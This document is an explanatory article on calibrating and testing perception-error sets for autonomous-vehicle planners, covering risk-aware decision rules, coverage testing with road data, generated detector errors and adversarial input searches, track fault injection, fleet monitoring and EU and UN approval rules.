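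In 1,000 simulations, a vehicle had to avoid an obstacle that moved towards it. The predictions of the obstacle's path were off by 0.5 m in each direction. A planner that calculated CVaR from those predictions avoided the obstacle in 67.5% of runs, and the calibrated planner avoided it in all of them. The calibrated planner also took less than half the time to compute each step, because it did the calibration in advance.

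The guarantee holds only on average over all obstacle paths. The calibrated planner exceeded the permitted risk for the particular path in 6.0% of runs, compared with 52.9% for the other planner, although none of these cases led to a collision. The calibration recordings also contained the same 0.5 m error as the test, so the method was calibrated on the fault it had to correct.

Estimating risk from a few samples can miss rare outcomes. In Seo and Bajcsy's test with position pushes, a CVaR filter that averaged the worst 5% of sampled outcomes failed in 8.4% of runs, and one that averaged the worst half failed in 19.7%. The filter that searched the calibrated set for the worst prediction failed in 2.1%.

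The designer also has to choose how much of the tail to average, which needs a separate sweep. Li and colleagues tested values from the worst 10% to all outcomes and chose the worst 25%. At the cautious end, their simulated car treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze, while averaging all outcomes led to more violations.

### Counting the cost of errors outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty to the worst-case rule for harmful errors outside the set. If the set misses the true outcome with probability of at most α, the largest possible expected loss of an action is

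*L*in + α × max(0, *L*out − *L*in)

where *L*in and *L*out are the action's worst losses inside and outside the set. The planner chooses the action for which this total is lowest.

For the braking example, let the loss be 0 for braking late and stopping in time, 1 for braking at once, and 101 for a collision. Suppose the set allows the obstacle to be up to 0.25 m closer than reported and misses 0.5% of cases. Braking late is safe inside the set, so its total is 0.005 × 101 = 0.505. Braking at once has a higher total of 1, provided the obstacle is never closer than 38.1 m, so the planner brakes late. If the set misses 1% of cases, the total for braking late rises to 1.01 and the planner brakes at once. A planner that considers only cases inside the set brakes late either way.

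The rule fails if the region outside the set has no limit. Suppose it includes an obstacle only 20 m away, which the car would hit even if it braked at once. At 0.5%, braking at once has a total of 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 1.5, compared with 0.505 for braking late. The planner would choose to brake late however often the set missed the true distance. The designer must either define an outer limit for plausible errors or make the loss depend on impact speed, so that braking early still lowers the loss when a collision is unavoidable.

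Wang and Dobriban also derive their rule for a set whose coverage holds in every situation, whereas ordinary conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average. In fog, a set calibrated the ordinary way may miss the true distance far more often than α suggests, which would make the penalty too small.

The researchers tested the rule on photographs from the public driving dataset BDD100K. A detector classified the space ahead, to the left and to the right as occupied or clear, and the planner chose an action. With the same sets, the new rule had lower average losses than the worst-case rule once the permitted miss rate reached 3%. The test covered only single decisions in eight possible situations and did not involve a moving vehicle. In a separate test on chest X-rays, the two rules performed almost identically at first, but when the researchers multiplied the loss for severe mistakes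 by ten, the new rule almost eliminated those mistakes.

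## Testing the set against road data

The radius chosen in a sweep depends on the recordings and simulations behind it. New road data can show whether real errors fall inside the set and whether the planner stays safe when they do. A team can test both in this order:

1. Obtain reference values for the true states that are more accurate than the sensors under test.
2. Set aside test recordings that share no drive and no place with the calibration data.
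3. Measure coverage overall, then by distance, weather, object type and occlusion (how much of an object is hidden).
4. Inspect every miss, which is any case where the error fell outside the set.
5. Run the planner in closed loop, where its actions affect what happens next, with recorded or modelled errors.
6. Repeat the most important faults on a test track, and keep measuring after deployment.

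### A reference better than the sensors

The reference has its own errors, and if these are independent of the sensor's errors, they make the sensor look less accurate than it is. A reference as noisy as the sensor makes the measured errors 41% larger, but one that is three times as accurate makes them only 5% larger.

Errors that the reference and the sensor share have the opposite effect. If annotators label objects using the same lidar as the perception software, and that lidar is misaligned by 20 cm, the labels and the readings are wrong by the same amount and the test shows no error. The reference should therefore come from a separate instrument. A team can survey the position of a stopped obstacle, or fit a moving target car with a satellite positioning receiver that uses correction signals.

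On public roads, later readings can serve as a reference for earlier ones. As the car brakes towards an obstacle, it measures the remaining distance more accurately. Adding the distance travelled to a later reading gives an estimate of the starting distance. If the speed reading is off by 3 cm/s throughout a 5 s approach, this estimate is off by 15 cm. This method also cannot detect a bias that is the same at every distance.

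If the set has a radius of 1 m and the reference is accurate to 0.1 m, a measured error between 0.9 m and 1.1 m could be inside or outside the set. A cautious team counts it as outside.

### Splitting by drive and place

Two drives through the same junction share its parked cars, signs and sight lines. If one is in the calibration data and the other in the test data, the result is weak evidence about junctions the car has never seen. A team that wants to drive in new districts should keep whole districts out of the calibration data.

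The scenes used to train the perception software have to stay separate too. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on one part of the nuScenes dataset, recorded the detectors' errors on a second part and ran the final tests on a third.

### How many drives a test needs

If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent drives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

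*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent drives without a miss | Miss rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An hour of road data at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.008%. But if the hour contains 20 separate approaches to obstacles, the upper bound is 13.9% at best.

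One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 or 6,300 drives, respectively. The team has to set the number of drives in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if the team stops as soon as the result looks good.

Accident rates are far too low to test this way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years, and any change to the software in that time could invalidate the result.

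### Coverage by condition and the inspection of misses

Four distance bands, three weather types, three object types and three occlusion levels make 108 groups. Testing 99% coverage in every group would take at least 299 cases in each, or 32,292 in total. Testing each factor separately is more practical because it needs only 13 groups. Engineers can then add the combinations they have reason to worry about, such as a half-hidden pedestrian in rain.

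Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the true miss rate is 1% everywhere and each of the 108 groups has 100 cases, about two groups will have four or more misses by chance. The team should therefore retest a suspicious group on new drives before changing its radius.

Inspecting a miss shows what to change. If the label was wrong, the reference needs correcting. If the software matched a detection to the wrong object, the matching rule needs fixing. If a known kind of fault exceeded its limit, the radius is too small. If the kind of fault is new, it belongs in the error list.

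Wrong labels can hide real misses as well as create false ones, so a team that corrects labels only where it found misses will overestimate coverage. It should also check the labels in a random sample of the cases that appeared to be covered. If the team enlarges the set because of a miss, it should test the new set on different recordings, because the original ones have become calibration data.

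### What public datasets can show

| Dataset | What it contains | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Camera, lidar and radar recordings with labelled objects | Measuring perception errors | Labels only twice a second |
| Waymo Open | Camera and lidar recordings with labelled objects, plus a larger collection of object tracks | Measuring perception errors; studying how others move | Software produced the tracks in the larger collection, so they have perception errors too |
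| nuPlan | Many hours of object tracks and a simulator for planners | Running a planner in closed loop | Software produced most of the tracks |
| highD | Vehicle tracks from drone video of German motorways | Setting limits on how other vehicles move | No readings from a car's own sensors, and no pedestrians or junctions |

Even if all 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes dataset were independent and contained no misses, they would only put an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. The 150 scenes in the official validation split would give a limit of 2%.

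The time between its labels also matters. A car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m in the half second between two labels. If a team fills the gap by assuming constant speed, it misplaces a car braking at 6 m/s² by up to 19 cm, about three quarters of the 25 cm margin for late braking.

Serious faults are rare in all four datasets, which come mostly from working equipment in ordinary traffic, so a team can't use the data to estimate how often a sensor freezes or slips out of alignment. To test against these faults, the team has to add them to the recordings or cause them on a track.

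### Generating realistic detector errors

A test that replays recorded errors covers only the errors that happened to occur. EMPERROR is a perception error model that generates new ones in the style of a particular detector. Hanselmann and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They ran a detector on recorded scenes and stored its output next to the true scene.
2. One network receives the true scene, a map and the detector's output. It condenses the errors into a latent code of 32 numbers per object.
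3. A second network receives only the true scene and the map. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code.
4. A third network, the decoder, turns the codes and the scene back into a list of detected objects.
5. Training adjusts all three networks so that the decoder reproduces the detector's real output and the first two networks agree on the codes.

After training, the first network is no longer needed. Drawing codes from the range that the second network predicts gives new sets of plausible detections. The model also has 128 spare slots that can become phantom objects. Unlike simpler models, which alter each object separately, it processes all objects together, so it can reproduce related errors, such as a row of parked cars that all appear to face the wrong way.

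Hanselmann and colleagues used EMPERROR and simpler models to imitate three camera-based detectors. They measured how much each model's accuracy differed from the real detector's and added up the differences across confidence levels. The table lists EMPERROR's total first and the best simpler model's second; lower totals are better.

| Detector | Precision | Position error | Orientation error | Speed error |
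|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.038 / 0.052 | 0.053 / 0.116 | 0.060 / 0.059 | 0.133 / 0.204 |
| BEVFormer | 0.046 / 0.068 | 0.069 / 0.142 | 0.069 / 0.061 | 0.044 / 0.145 |
| StreamPETR | 0.056 / 0.066 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 0.087 / 0.088 | 0.046 / 0.089 |

EMPERROR matched the real detectors more closely than the simpler models did on every measure except orientation, where a simpler model did slightly better for two of the three detectors. Without EMPERROR's slots for phantom objects, the difference in position error for DETR3D rose from 0.053 to 0.115, about the same as for the simpler models.

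The researchers then searched for errors that would make a planner crash. The planner, a network trained to imitate human drivers, plans 3 s ahead from the detected objects, a map, the car's speed and a navigation command. The search starts from the most likely code and takes up to 100 small steps that bring the planned path closer to another object. Every number in the code must stay within κ standard deviations of its mean, so the search covers a learned perturbation set with radius κ.

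The table shows how often the planned path hit another object.

| Detector | Real output | Most likely output of the model | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase was 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20% with BEVFormer. With DETR3D, the errors in successful attacks were about the same size as the detector's real errors or smaller. They mostly made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly, for example in stationary traffic. A coverage test that checked only the size of each error would not have flagged them.

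The search found a harmful error in 6.20% of scenes, but this does not show how often such errors occur on the road. A κ of 3 covers far less than 99.7% of random draws, because a scene with 20 objects and 128 spare slots has 4,736 numbers in its codes, and a draw would almost never keep all of them within three standard deviations. The search may also push many numbers to their limits at once, which is an unlikely combination, although a penalty on improbable codes discourages this.

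The planner was a simple prototype. Even with the detectors' real output, its planned path hit something in more than 3% of scenes. The test also judged a single 3 s plan per scene, so the planner had no chance to correct it.

### Three policies with similar accuracy

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, May 2026) compared three driving policies that learned from recordings of junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. The first was a simple network trained to copy the recorded driver, and the second was a transformer trained to do the same. The third had the same structure as the simple network but was also trained against another network, which was trained to distinguish its paths from human ones.

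Each policy received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps. The team ran the policies on an Audi Q8 at three crossings, but the policies did not control the car. With exact inputs, every policy's average error was between 0.05 and 0.07 m.

The researchers then altered the inputs by up to 0.05 each, in the direction that increased the error most. After a single step of this attack, the end of the predicted path was off by 1.9 to 3.0 m. After ten smaller steps, the errors were as follows:

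| Policy | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 5.3 m | 8.0 m | 5.9 m | 6.4 m |
| Transformer | 6.8 m | 5.4 m | 6.8 m | 6.3 m |
| Trained against a second network | 5.8 m | 8.0 m | 5.3 m | 6.4 m |

Each policy was the most robust at one crossing, and their averages were almost identical, so testing at only one crossing would have favored a policy that was not the most robust elsewhere. Accuracy on exact inputs would not have revealed these differences. Some of the variation may be chance, because the policies ran in live traffic and did not face identical scenes.

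The altered paths often stayed smooth while leaving the lane, so a check that rejects only physically impossible paths would have accepted many of them.

The errors are probably worse than realistic faults would cause, because Mohan and colleagues used the same radius for every input without scaling. A radius of 0.05 lets a position change by only 5 cm. If the software stores lane curvature per metre, the same 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attack could also alter the flags that mark whether an object exists, which are always exactly 0 or 1 in real data.

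### Why replayed logs mislead

Both studies tested their planners in *open loop*, meaning the planner's output had no effect on the scene. This works for measuring perception errors because the recorded car was actually at the logged position. It becomes misleading once the planner would have driven differently.

Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind it. In the replay, a phantom obstacle makes the planner brake at 6 m/s². The car behind follows its recorded path and hits the test car 2.2 s later, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide danger. If a recorded pedestrian waited because the car was close, the replayed pedestrian still waits when the planner has slowed down and left a gap that a real pedestrian might step into.

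The sensor readings become wrong too. After braking for 0.5 s, the simulated car is 0.75 m behind its recorded position, and after 1 s it is 3 m behind. A recorded distance of 30 m to an object ahead should by then be 33 m, so the replay itself has introduced an error larger than many perturbation sets allow.

In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator moves the car as the planner commands and lets other road users respond. At each step, it calculates the true state, adds an error suited to that state and passes the result to the planner. The errors have to persist realistically across steps. EMPERROR generates errors one moment at a time, so a closed-loop test would also need a model of how long errors last, such as the Markov chain that Piazzoni and colleagues used for missed detections.

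| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Error inside the set | Expected result | The planner or its model of the car is wrong |
| Error outside the set | Harmless miss | The set may be too small |

A fixed list of test cases can hide differences between planners. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) tested two protections against printed patterns on stop signs that fool a camera. One protection compared several detectors with a map, and the other did nothing. The two received similar scores on some test cases, so a team using only those cases would have concluded that the working protection was useless.

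The researchers therefore searched for the sign positions and patterns most likely to defeat the protection. They found none that did in 150 attempts, each taking about an hour to simulate. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here, because the attempts were not independent random cases.

Three signs were also tested on a real vehicle. They scored 0.68, 0.70 and 1.00 in simulation and 0.82, 0.87 and 1.00 on the vehicle. The order was the same, but three results fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so a team needs many more comparisons before it can rely on its simulator.

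### Injecting faults on a track

A track test can show whether the real car responds to a fault as the simulation predicted. The simplest method is to alter the data between the sensor and the planner. For example, software can add 2 m to the measured distance to an obstacle, repeat an old reading or drop readings for half a second. The obstacle should be a soft target that the car can hit without damage.

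In the running example, the team could place the target at a true distance of 38 m and report it to the planner as 40 m. A planner that brakes immediately should stop 11.75 m before the target. A nominal planner that brakes 0.9 s late should hit it at about 4.6 m/s. Running both shows that the fault reached the planner. The team should begin at 5 m/s, where the car stops in 4.6 m, and raise the speed only while the results match the predictions.

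The test car also needs an emergency brake that does not use the altered data. At 15 m/s, a brake that takes 0.2 s to react has to trigger at least 21.75 m before the target. It would interrupt any test in which the planner stops with less than 3 m to spare. Tests of smaller margins have to run at full speed without this brake, and with nobody near the target.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a similar test. Approval authorities have to check the vehicle's reaction to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in signals that imitate the failure. The test covers one fault at a time, so manufacturers have to decide which combinations to test.

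The regulation also contains tests for excessive caution. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The tests must also confirm that it does not disrupt traffic by stopping too often. A planner with an oversized perturbation set could fail both tests.

At 54 km/h, the regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into its lane in plain view at least 1.5 s, or 22.5 m, ahead. The car in the running example needs 26.25 m to stop, so it would fail even with exact readings. It fails because it takes 0.5 s to react, while the regulation's formula assumes 0.1 s.

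### Signs that the set has gone stale

A set can be right at launch and wrong a year later. Several signs point to this:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More misses than the coverage target allows | Any change in the sensors, software or surroundings |
| Average error moves away from zero | A sensor has shifted |
| Longer gaps in detection | Dirt, wear or a software update |
| Sensors disagree more often | One of them is failing |
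| More emergency braking or use of the fallback path | Larger errors, or behaviour by others that the set did not include |
| Weather, roads or vehicles absent from the calibration data | The car has moved into new conditions |

At the permitted miss rate of 1%, a fleet should see about 10 misses in 1,000 independent approaches. The chance of seeing 18 or more at that rate is less than 2%, so a count that high justifies an investigation.

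A team should monitor the whole distribution of errors, because counting misses reveals a change too slowly when the permitted miss rate is 0.1%. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and a sensor develops a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. The expected number of misses in 1,000 approaches rises from 1 to 2.6, which could easily be chance. The expected number of errors beyond the old 90th percentile rises from 100 to 163, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

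The fleet also has to save a random sample of its approaches to obstacles. If cars upload data only after hard braking, the team never learns about an obstacle that perception missed and the car happened to pass safely. The team should repeat the coverage test after a sensor change, a software update or a move to a new city, without waiting for warning signs.

### What regulators accept as evidence

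In the EU, manufacturers have to show that perception has "adequate robustness" to faulty sensor data and bad weather. The regulation does not specify what coverage or radius is "adequate", so the manufacturer has to justify its own figures. The manufacturer should also test plausible extremes beyond those in its recordings. Simulation results can support the case if the manufacturer shows that they agree with physical tests, but simulation alone is not enough for approval.

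After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicles perform as predicted in the original assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly for automated parking, and left the fault and track tests unchanged.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, show that their test tools are credible, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, adds in *ADS* (2026) that they must document a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. According to a meeting report on the same site, the drafts relied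 more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests.

The forum approved two texts. One is a global technical regulation, on which China is basing mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The other is a UN Regulation for vehicle approval, which is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

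The United States is still preparing guidance. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on topics including safety cases, testing methods and data monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that keeps together its coverage results, record of inspected misses and track tests will have much of the evidence these rules require, but it still has to argue that its perturbation set is large enough.
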